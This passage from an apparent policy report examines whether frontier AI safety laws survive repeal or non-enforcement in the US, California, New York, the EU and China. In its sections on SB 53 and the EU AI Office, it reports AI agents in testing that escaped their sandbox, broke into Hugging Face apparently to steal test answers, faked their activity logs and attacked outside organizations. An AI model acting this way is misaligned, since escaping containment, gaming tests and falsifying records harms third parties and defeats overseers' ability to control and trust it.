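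These very large effects come from a year-by-year model with many control variables, the kind of design that produced unstable results for Lowande and Poznansky. The direction of the effects is still plausible. Trump faced little of this resistance in January 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and he had just won an election.

Some orders survive because people come to depend on them, which political scientists call policy feedback. If an order leads oil companies to build offshore rigs, for example, the companies will lobby against a reversal. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical model of interest-group politics, shows how a group too weak to get what it wants from Congress might benefit from a sympathetic president's order. The order strengthens the group or reduces opposition, which makes the policy harder for a later president to remove.

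Biden's reporting duty, with its confidential reports, created few defenders. A duty to hire independent auditors, like the one in Illinois, might create more, because audit firms would earn money from it and so have a reason to defend it, even if the audits did little for safety.

### What makes Congress change its statutes

Researchers have measured how long federal statutes last by counting amendments, counting repeals, or tracking the programs that statutes create. None of these measures can be compared directly with the 74% survival rate for executive orders.

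Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied whether Congress later amended its significant laws, either to strengthen or to weaken them. Laws from diverse political coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and the Senate at the time of passage also affected durability. A unified majority can write the law it wants and protect it against later change, without the compromises that a mixed coalition has to accept and that some of its members may want to reopen. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected whether a law changed.

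This finding is compatible with Thrower's finding that conflict with Congress makes executive orders last longer, because the two studies measure different things. Thrower counts only the complete removal of an order, and a president who fears Congress can write a modest order without bargaining over each clause. Maltzman and Shipan count any later amendment to a statute, and a statute from a divided Congress may contain a bargain that nobody likes much. Congress could amend such a law often without repealing it.

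If Maltzman and Shipan's pattern holds, Congress would be more likely to amend a federal frontier AI law that trades safety duties for preemption than a law passed by one strong majority. An early amendment might strengthen the duties or narrow the preemption clause, so it would not necessarily be bad for safety.

The longest record of outright repeal is a dataset of major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes a survival analysis of these laws. Repeals became more likely as voters removed the coalition that had passed a law and opinion in Congress shifted to the left or right. They became less likely as the distance between the House and the Senate grew. The line example predicts the second result, since a repeal needs both chambers and distant chambers can seldom agree on one.

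Congress can also end a program while leaving its statute in force. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found that Congress often ended domestic federal programs and often restructured them, contrary to the popular belief that federal programs never die. They linked these changes, and budget cuts, to large differences in party makeup between the Congress that created a program and the one that inherited it.

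The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would depend on a program of this kind. The Commerce Department would need staff who could judge evidence about advanced models, and Congress decides each year how much to spend on that staff. A later Congress could keep the duty on developers but cut the office that receives their reports.

### Why there are no matching figures for the EU and China

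No equivalent study seems to follow every EU regulation or Chinese departmental rule from adoption to repeal. The partial figures cannot replace one, because the European Parliament's count of completed laws mixes new laws with amendments and China's count of batch repeals leaves out departmental rules. Calculating a survival rate would also require knowing how many texts were in force at the start.

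Counting repeals would mislead, as with China's hazardous-chemicals regulation. The EU also repealed its 1995 data protection directive in 2018, but only because the General Data Protection Regulation, which is stricter in many respects, replaced it. A useful study would have to compare the old and new texts duty by duty.

Tsebelis offers some indirect evidence on the EU. Until the Single European Act of 1987, national governments in practice made Council decisions unanimously, so each was a veto player. The act led them to use qualified majorities instead, and within five years the EU passed hundreds of new laws and completed its single market. This shows that Council voting rules can have large effects on the making of new laws, but it doesn't show how often the EU removes old ones.

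For Chinese departmental rules, even the theory is only a rough guide. Applying it requires knowing the players' positions, and ministries rarely publish their disagreements. The visible reversals, such as the loosening of data-export rules in 2024, are individual cases that may not be typical.

### How frontier safety duties differ from the average rule

The American averages cover a wide mix of orders, including ones that reserve land, adjust federal pay, deploy troops and impose sanctions. Most of these orders never became an issue in a national election, but AI policy did in 2024, when Trump campaigned on revoking Biden's order. The 11% average therefore probably understates the risk to a contested AI order.

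Biden issued Order 14110 when Republicans controlled the House. According to Thrower's findings, this should have helped the order survive, but it lasted less than 15 months.

Governments also consider durability when they choose which form a rule will take. A president who has the votes for a statute may prefer one, and turns to an executive order when Congress will not act. The most contested policies may therefore end up in orders. If so, part of any difference in how long orders and statutes last would come from the policies themselves, and an unpopular safety duty put into a statute could not be expected to last as long as the average statute.

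An order that has never been revoked may still be revoked later. Lowande and Poznansky cite a Clinton order on environmental justice as an example of lasting executive action, since it had survived George W. Bush's presidency and Trump's first term. Trump revoked it on January 21, 2025, almost 31 years after Clinton signed it. Lowande and Poznansky's data ends in the first half of 2021, so it includes neither this revocation nor the many others Trump made in January 2025.

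Researchers usually judge whether a rule has survived by checking official records of its text. If a president left an order's reporting requirement in place but told officials to stop collecting the reports, the order would still count among the 74% that survived.

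## Can a duty be emptied while its text stays in force?

Yes, and emptying a duty usually takes fewer people than repealing it. The official who enforces the duty can ignore violations or settle serious cases for small sums, and whoever controls the budget can leave that official short of staff. Legislators never have to vote on the duty itself, and courts seldom step in.

The 2024 TikTok law is a recent American example. It barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17, 2025, and it took effect two days later. On January 20 President Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he kept extending the pause until a joint venture took over TikTok's American business a year later. Congress did not amend the law in that time.

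### Can a US court make an agency enforce the law?

U.S. courts usually cannot force an agency to enforce a statute. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop the states from using drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency declined, and an appeals court ordered it to act. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, ruling that judges should presume they have no power to review an agency's decision not to enforce.

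The Court reasoned that an agency must decide whether someone broke the law and whether the case deserves its limited staff and money, and that it knows more about these questions than a judge does. The Court added that an agency that does nothing isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property. It also said the agency's choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which American courts have traditionally left alone.

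This makes non-enforcement much easier than repeal. The Reagan administration lost the airbag case because it could not justify removing the rule. If it had kept the rule and quietly stopped penalizing carmakers, a court would probably not have asked for a justification.

The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* (2020) sets out exceptions to the presumption. Congress can write enforcement guidelines into a statute, and a court can then check whether the agency followed them. For example, one statute required the secretary of labor to sue over a union election after finding probable cause of a violation, and in 1975 the Supreme Court let a losing candidate challenge the secretary's refusal to sue. A court may also review an agency's inaction if the agency openly adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory responsibilities.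 An agency can avoid that exception by reducing enforcement without announcing it.

Courts can enforce even a clear duty only if someone has the right to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states argued that federal law required immigration officers to arrest certain people. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the states had no standing, since a person or state normally has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes somebody else.

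**Budgets and staff.** Congress decides how much money an agency gets, but the agency often decides how to divide it. The Indian Health Service closed a program for disabled children that it had funded from a general appropriation, and the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that courts could not review the decision. If Congress gave the Commerce Department one sum for all its AI work, the department could probably move its frontier safety staff to chip exports without a court stopping it. Congress can prevent this by reserving money for a named purpose.

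A court can block staff cuts that would leave an agency unable to perform its duties. In April 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent dismissal notices to about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, while every consumer statute it enforced stayed in place. A federal judge initially blocked the layoffs because 200 people could not perform the duties Congress had given the bureau. The plaintiffs included the employees' union, whose members stood to lose their jobs.

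**Lenient settlements.** Prosecutors can also agree to drop a case if the company accepts certain conditions. *Law Enforcement as Political Question*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, calls these deferred prosecution agreements "an increasingly significant executive practice". In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that a trial judge could not reject one for being too lenient. Judges have somewhat more say over a civil settlement if the parties ask the court to make it an order, but the parties can instead settle privately and withdraw the suit.

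There is no federal frontier safety duty in force to which these cases could apply. They would matter a great deal if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, because a hostile administration could leave the statute's text unchanged while using little of it.

### Who can enforce SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek penalties | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general; a state office for missing or false filings | The European Commission |
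| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Private suits for a breach | None for the penalty | None under the act | Possibly by consumer groups, but untested |
| Penalties available from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and has no minimum, so the attorney general could settle for a token amount. Even the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, which is more than $500 million.

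California also has a general Unfair Competition Law that treats the breach of another statute as unfair competition. Someone who lost money because a developer broke SB 53 might try to sue under it, though the argument is untested. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) states that nothing in the RAISE Act creates a private right of action, so private parties cannot sue under the act itself.

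California gives private plaintiffs more power to sue in other fields. Proposition 65, a 1986 initiative on toxic chemicals, lets almost anyone sue a company for failing to warn the public if prosecutors do not act within 60 days of being notified. Businesses complain that lawyers use it to extract settlements over trivial risks, which may be one reason legislators did not copy it for AI. California courts, like federal ones, rarely order a prosecutor to bring a case, so the public has little recourse if the attorney general does not enforce SB 53.

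Voters in both states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a new governor cannot order the office to drop a case. A governor can still affect the office's budget. In California the governor may reduce any item of spending before signing the budget, though a two-thirds vote of each chamber can restore it. That governor also controls the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and can decide how closely to read them.

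New York has protected part of its enforcement from budget cuts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) makes large developers share the full cost of administering the law. They must also file a disclosure statement, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services can charge them $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. According to MultiState, California's law has no such funding provision. Cutting the New York office would save taxpayers little, but the head of the department, whom the governor appoints, could still hire few examiners.

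Hiring may be difficult even with the money. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), notes that one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### What California has done with SB 53

The first public allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. OpenAI disputed this. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but it has not publicly brought a case.

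A more serious incident followed in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, when AI agents escaped the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty mainly covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations.

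On that account, the state didn't fail to enforce the law, because the law did not apply. But a stricter official might have disagreed, because SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. California's emergency office could at least have argued that the company should have reported the incident, but it was not required to.

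California Attorney General Rob Bonta took a tougher line. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued, accusing OpenAI in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of misleading the public about its safeguards and of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

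The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's 1872 public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they let a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. So the most forceful state action against a frontier developer to date rests mainly on laws written without AI in mind.

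These general laws also let other states act. Alabama has no frontier AI statute, but its Republican attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the same attack (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). If California officials lost interest, officials in other states could continue unless Congress stopped them.

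Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies are complying with SB 53. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, though companies may have trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first yearly report on incidents in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If an attorney general stopped enforcing the law, the public might not notice for some time.

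### The European Commission can act alone, or not at all

Repealing Article 55 of the AI Act would require a proposal from the Commission and votes in Parliament and the Council, but the Commission can leave it unenforced without anyone else's approval. The act gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models, so no national regulator can step in if it does nothing.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, a department inside the Commission, has been able to demand documents and test a model directly, including through access to its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine the developer.

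The office had about 125 staff in 2025. Only one of its units deals with AI safety, while others handle research, robotics and innovation policy. Parliament and the Council agree on the EU's budget, but the Commission decides how many of its officials examine frontier models. The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also gave the office more systems to supervise, so it may have to divide the same staff between those systems and frontier models.

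The office's first major test comes from the same summer incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, partly to learn whether the agents had hit anyone in the EU. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

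A case would face a legal obstacle, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports that view, since it mentions risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. If the Commission instead accepted the companies' reading of the exemption, it could close the matter without changing the regulation, which would then not cover much of what developers do before release.

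Opening an investigation would not guarantee a quick result. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also end a case by accepting a developer's commitments to reduce a systemic risk, making them binding and declaring that it has no further grounds to act. Strong commitments might protect the public better than a fine, but the Commission decides whether they are strong enough.

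**If the Commission does not act.** A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but neither can make the office open a case.

The EU treaties allow suits against an institution that fails to act. The complainant must first call on the institution to act and then wait two months. As with suits to annul a law, member states and Parliament can bring these suits far more easily than private groups can. The Court can rule against the Commission only if the law required the Commission to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a legal deadline for defining which chemicals disrupt hormones. A similar victory is unlikely under the AI Act, because the Commission "may" fine a developer and has no deadline for doing so.

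Consumer organizations may also be able to enforce Article 55, because the AI Act is on the list of EU laws for which approved groups can sue companies in national courts on behalf of consumers. No court has yet decided whether this right to sue covers Article 55. A group would have to show that a developer's poor risk assessment threatened consumers' collective interests, and the company would probably argue that only the Commission can enforce that article.

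### How strictness varies in China

Chinese regulators have even more room to change how strictly they enforce a rule. The generative AI measures require services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Officials turned the filing into something close to a license, since companies generally wait for acceptance before offering a chatbot to the public. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. More companies were applying, so the figures do not prove that standards fell, but officials could have accepted far fewer under the same text.

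Much of the standard that companies must meet is set outside the measures. In early 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued a technical document on testing models, which advised, among other things, that a model should refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions it should not answer. The regulator could make filing harder or easier by asking for a different percentage.

Officials also summon company managers for talks or give them unpublished instructions. In February 2023, five months before the generative AI measures existed, regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. A company given such an instruction has little to challenge, and the public has no way of knowing when officials withdraw it.

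Enforcement often comes in campaigns. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration started a three-month campaign against misuse of AI, and unregistered services were among its first targets. By June it reported having dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. The filing requirement was nearly two years old by then, which suggests that many of these products had been operating without a filing and with little interference from regulators.

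Competition law is the clearest case of varying strictness. China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, and for twelve years regulators hardly used it against the big internet companies. After the leadership turned against what it called the disorderly expansion of capital, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, in April 2021. The legislature did not amend the law until the following year. By 2023, with growth slowing, officials were promising to support the same companies.

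Nobody outside the government could have forced either change. Chinese citizens can sue an agency that fails to protect their own person or property, and state prosecutors can sue agencies for inaction in fields such as pollution and food safety. Frontier AI safety is not an established field for these suits. Prosecutors also answer to the Party, so they are unlikely to challenge a relaxation that the Party wants.

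### Is an unenforced duty still worth having?

The Alibaba case also supports keeping a dormant law. When Chinese leaders wanted to act, they already had a statute they could use. An American or European government that inherited an unenforced frontier duty could start enforcing it immediately, but if the duty had been repealed, the government would have to get it through the legislature again.

Companies may also keep complying because they expect a later government to punish what they do now. The TikTok case offers some evidence. After Trump suspended enforcement, Apple and Google waited almost four weeks to restore the app, until the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be liable. The statute allowed penalties of $5,000 per user, which could have come to $850 billion for 170 million users, and the government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty. Oracle,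 which hosted TikTok's data, took the risk sooner.

So the fear of later liability changed behavior, but only until officials offered a strong enough promise. The sums at stake were also far larger than any in the state AI laws.

The government can penalize a violation only if it sues within the limitation period. SB 53's penalty section does not set one. California generally gives the state one year to sue for a penalty created by statute, so that limit probably applies here, though a court might count the year from when officials discovered the violation. Attorneys general serve four-year terms, so if the one elected in 2026 ignored a false statement that a developer made in 2027, a successor taking office in 2031 would almost certainly be too late to penalize it.

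Other enforcement deadlines are longer. California has four years to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, although the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. New York generally allows three years to seek statutory penalties, which is shorter than its attorney general's term. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without setting its own time limit, the default five-year federal limit would apply, which is longer than one presidential term. In China, an agency generally cannot punish a violation that it fails to discover within two years, or five if the violation harmed people's health or safety.

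Limitation periods matter less for continuing duties. A developer that still hasn't published a framework when a new attorney general takes office is breaking the law that day, even if the previous one tolerated the delay. It could much more easily escape liability for failing to file an incident report three years earlier.

Research on pollution suggests that companies respond to how regulators enforce the law as well as to what it requires. A 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Most of that effect came from mills the regulator had not fined. This implies that compliance would weaken if fines stopped, though AI developers are fewer and more visible than paper mills and may worry more about their reputations.

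AI developers' record on voluntary promises is not reassuring. KQED cites a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models reached certain levels of danger. No regulator could have penalized them for that. SB 53 at least makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its published framework, and an employee, journalist or investor can point to the violation even if the attorney general ignores it.

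## Does a rule that is hard to reverse serve safety?

A rule that is hard to repeal is usually also hard to improve, because legislators mostly amend a law by the same steps they use to repeal it. The 13 governments that could block a repeal of the AI Act's Article 55 could also block extending it to a danger nobody foresaw in 2024. This is a drawback for AI law because the technology can change a good deal while a legislature works on one bill.

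Some critics think the EU has already missed a chance to improve its AI Act because the law is hard to change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the EU's 2026 changes to the act "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, so the missed improvement was a lighter law. People who want a stricter law could make the same complaint about the procedure.

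### How a computing threshold goes out of date

The AI Act and California's SB 53 use the amount of computing in a model's training, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively, as a stand-in for what the model can do. But better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper recommends such thresholds mainly as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely.

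Suppose that in 2025 a developer needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. (The rate is invented for the example.) By 2026 a developer would need 4 × 10²⁵ operations, already below California's threshold. By 2028 a developer would need about 4.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold too. The model would be as dangerous as before, but it would fall below both thresholds.

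The same threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, developers far behind the frontier start to train models that exceed it.

| Date | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Start of 2027 (projected) | No figure | About 30 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (median forecast) | 165 | 81 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
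| Start of 2030 (projected) | No figure | More than 200 | Epoch AI |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast from a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives wide ranges around its 2028 medians, with 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold and 45 to 148 above California's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, counts only notable ones, so the rows are not strictly comparable. They still indicate that a threshold that covered two models in early 2025 will cover dozens within a few years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* still described 10²⁶ as above the frontier in March 2025, although in February xAI had released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch estimates to have passed it.

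Covering too many models can harm safety. The EU's AI Office has one unit for AI safety, and if the duties in Article 55 apply to 165 models, its staff will have less time for the few that matter most. California's SB 53 limits this problem with a revenue test. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents. It does not have to write a risk framework, and the law's penalty section applies only to large developers.

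The revenue test does not address dangerous models below the computing threshold. California's legislators recognized this in the statute's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. They wrote that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

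### Who has tried to change the number

California's legislature would have to pass a bill to change the state's threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller training run can then produce a dangerous model. But better hardware is a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models will cross it. The article leaves the Commission to decide which matters more.

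Political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, for the news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about catastrophic risks, also supported revising it, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their model is risky. So a higher threshold isn't necessarily bad for safety. It might let the AI Office concentrate on the most capable models, provided the Commission still designated dangerous models below the threshold.

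In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which is a little worrying because the act uses such criteria to identify risky models that the computing threshold misses. The Commission has the power to change the threshold quickly, but in April it still had not committed to an update, despite calls for one from experts and governments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

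### May one legislature bind the next?

Legal scholars use the term "entrenchment" for the deliberate protection of a rule from later majorities. The strict form is a statute that limits its own repeal. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) gives the example of a law that bans bicycles in the park and allows only a two-thirds majority to lift the ban.

If a law bans cycling in a park and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban, a later majority could try to repeal the two-thirds clause by a simple majority and then repeal the ban. Posner and Vermeule would prevent this by requiring a two-thirds vote to change either the ban or the clause. They admit that a later legislature might still get around the law without changing it, for instance by ordering the park police to ignore cyclists and concentrate on litter. A government that stops enforcing an AI statute gets around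 it in much the same way.

American courts do not accept laws that later legislatures cannot repeal. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court let Ohio move a county seat out of the town of Canfield, although an earlier statute had "permanently established" it there. Posner and Vermeule think that this rule against entrenchment has no good basis and that courts and scholars should drop it.

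Posner and Vermeule base their case largely on what a government can gain by binding its successors. Lenders may charge a government less interest if a later majority cannot easily refuse to repay. Members of Congress who agree that some military bases must close, but who would each fight for the base at home, can commit themselves to the closures in advance. People can also plan better when the law is stable. Ordinary statutes already provide some stability because they last until a legislature repeals them, but Posner and Vermeule see no reason why the same balance between stability and flexibility should suit every subject.

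They also argue that every legislature limits the next one. If a city replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel, it keeps bicycles out until a later majority pays to repave them. They ask why the law should allow the gravel but not the two-thirds clause. The comparison is clever but somewhat strained, because a bare majority can repave the paths if it is willing to pay, but it cannot override a two-thirds clause however much it is willing to spend.

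The democratic objection to entrenching a law is that voters should be able to change the law by changing their representatives. Julian Eule made this argument in 1987, and Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) made it again in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, a reply to Posner and Vermeule. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, summarize the critics as arguing that a later legislature usually knows more than an earlier one, and that an entrenched law multiplies the damage an extreme or badly motivated majority can do. In one of Eule's examples, Congress bars spending on nuclear weapons for ten years and entrenches the ban, just before a threat appears that only those weapons could deter.

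Posner and Vermeule accept that entrenchment makes it harder to act on new information, but they think the size of this drawback varies, so legislators should weigh it case by case. The drawback is unusually large for AI because a given number of computing operations, unlike a government's promise to repay a loan, does not mean the same thing ten years later.

Even a rule that takes a supermajority to change depends on later majorities choosing to respect it. The Senate's 60-vote rule is one of the few working examples of entrenchment that Posner and Vermeule found, since the Senate's own rules require a supermajority to change it. They noted in 2002 that later Senates had obeyed it. In 2013, a simple majority got around it for most nominations by voting to reinterpret the rule instead of amending it.

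### Protection without an unrepealable law

Politicians who cannot make a law unrepealable can protect it in other ways, which Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment. They can adopt policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or move decisions to a body likely to stay on their side.

Social Security, the American public pension program, has no special legal protection. Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that millions of people would defend it, and he boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. For climate policy, Levinson and Sachs discuss a proposal by the law professor Richard Lazarus to create tradable emission permits. Companies that had invested in the permits would then lobby to keep the law. Lazarus also suggested linking the statute to a treaty, which would make it politically harder to abandon,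 and giving its regulators some of the independence of a central bank.

Levinson and Sachs find it odd that public law condemns formal entrenchment but mostly ignores functional entrenchment, when both can produce the same result. They do not conclude that either is always bad. Supporters of a good climate law or a bad tax break can use the same methods.

Functional entrenchment could preserve the wrong parts of a frontier safety duty. For example, large developers that have already paid to comply might defend an outdated threshold because it burdens their smaller rivals.

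### How much of this applies to a safety statute

The democratic objection barely applies to SB 53 as it stands, because the law has no clause limiting its own repeal and a later legislature can repeal it by the ordinary procedure. The objection would apply more strongly to a statute that California voters passed by initiative, because legislators might need voters' approval to amend it.

An EU regulation is somewhere in between. A simple majority in Parliament cannot repeal it, but that limit comes from the EU's treaties and applies to all such laws. The members who passed the AI Act did not add any protection of their own. The objection that this limit makes Article 55 undemocratic therefore applies to EU lawmaking in general.

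The argument from predictability applies better. A developer that spends heavily on testing has reason to want the duty to last, because after a repeal a rival could skip the tests and undercut it. But this supports a lasting duty to test dangerous models more than a lasting definition of which models are dangerous. Lawmakers can separate the duty from the definition, and the harder problem is deciding who can adjust the definition.

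### Letting officials adjust the details

Under a delegated power, officials can update a threshold without reopening the whole law. A government or Commission that disliked the duty could use the same power to release developers from it. The FRONTIER Act has the worst design in this respect, because officials could apparently raise its thresholds but not lower them, whereas the AI Act allows both.

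Lawmakers could limit the Commission's power to change the computing threshold in Article 51 by barring changes that reduce protection. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the Commission relax some duties for AI in regulated products, but only if this "does not reduce the overall level of protection". Article 51 has no such condition. If Parliament and the Council added one, a government that opposed a higher threshold would have a clearer rule to cite in court, though judges would still have to decide how much protection a given threshold provides.

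California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, but it does not have to consider the definition of catastrophic risk or the size of the penalties.

The statute lists criteria for deciding which models and developers the law should cover. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and the test should be simple and verifiable by outsiders. These criteria favor another fixed number. A threshold that moved with the world's largest training run would stay closer to the frontier, but a company could then become covered or exempt because of what a competitor did. Even the current threshold is hard for outsiders to check. When developers do not disclose enough about a model's training, Epoch AI has to estimate the computing used from the model's benchmark results.

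A hostile governor could pressure the department to recommend a definition that exempted most developers. The federal government could also influence the recommendations, because the department must align them with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. But the review is hard to abuse, because only the legislature can adopt the recommendations. The legislature can also easily ignore them, because it does not have to vote on them.

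**Expiry dates.** A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Posner and Vermeule call it the mirror image of entrenchment, because supporters must win a new vote to keep the law, while opponents only have to prevent one. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban expired in September 2004 without a vote to repeal it. SB 53 has no sunset clause. If it had one, a hostile legislature could end the duty by not renewing it.

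Some temporary laws outlast their expiry dates. Congress set the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 to expire in 2010, and Levinson and Sachs cite observers who thought Republicans had designed the cuts so that letting them expire would be politically painful. Congress extended them in 2010 and made most of them permanent in 2013. Taxpayers would have noticed a higher bill at once, but few people would notice if a developer stopped summarizing its risk assessments.

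An expiry date is more useful on an exemption than on a duty. Colorado, for example, put one on its grace period for correcting violations. Lawmakers could do the same when they raise a computing threshold, so that it returns to its old level after three years unless someone makes the case for keeping the higher one.

### Frameworks that companies write themselves

SB 53 avoids some of the updating problem by leaving most technical detail to developers. A large developer must write a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and handles internal use, among other subjects. It must review the framework at least once a year. A developer that discovers a new danger in March can add a test for it in April without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

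A hostile government cannot rewrite these frameworks, which is an advantage over rules that an agency controls, but it can weaken them indirectly. For example, developers must describe how they incorporate national standards, so a company could cite a weakened federal standard to justify weakening its own framework.

The larger risk comes from the developers. SB 53 lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can lawfully weaken its framework. It can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

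California enforces the promises a company makes. The EU's approach is better protected against weak promises, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever their own documents say. This requirement also gives the EU a standard for judging those promises.

### Would a practice survive if one law fell?

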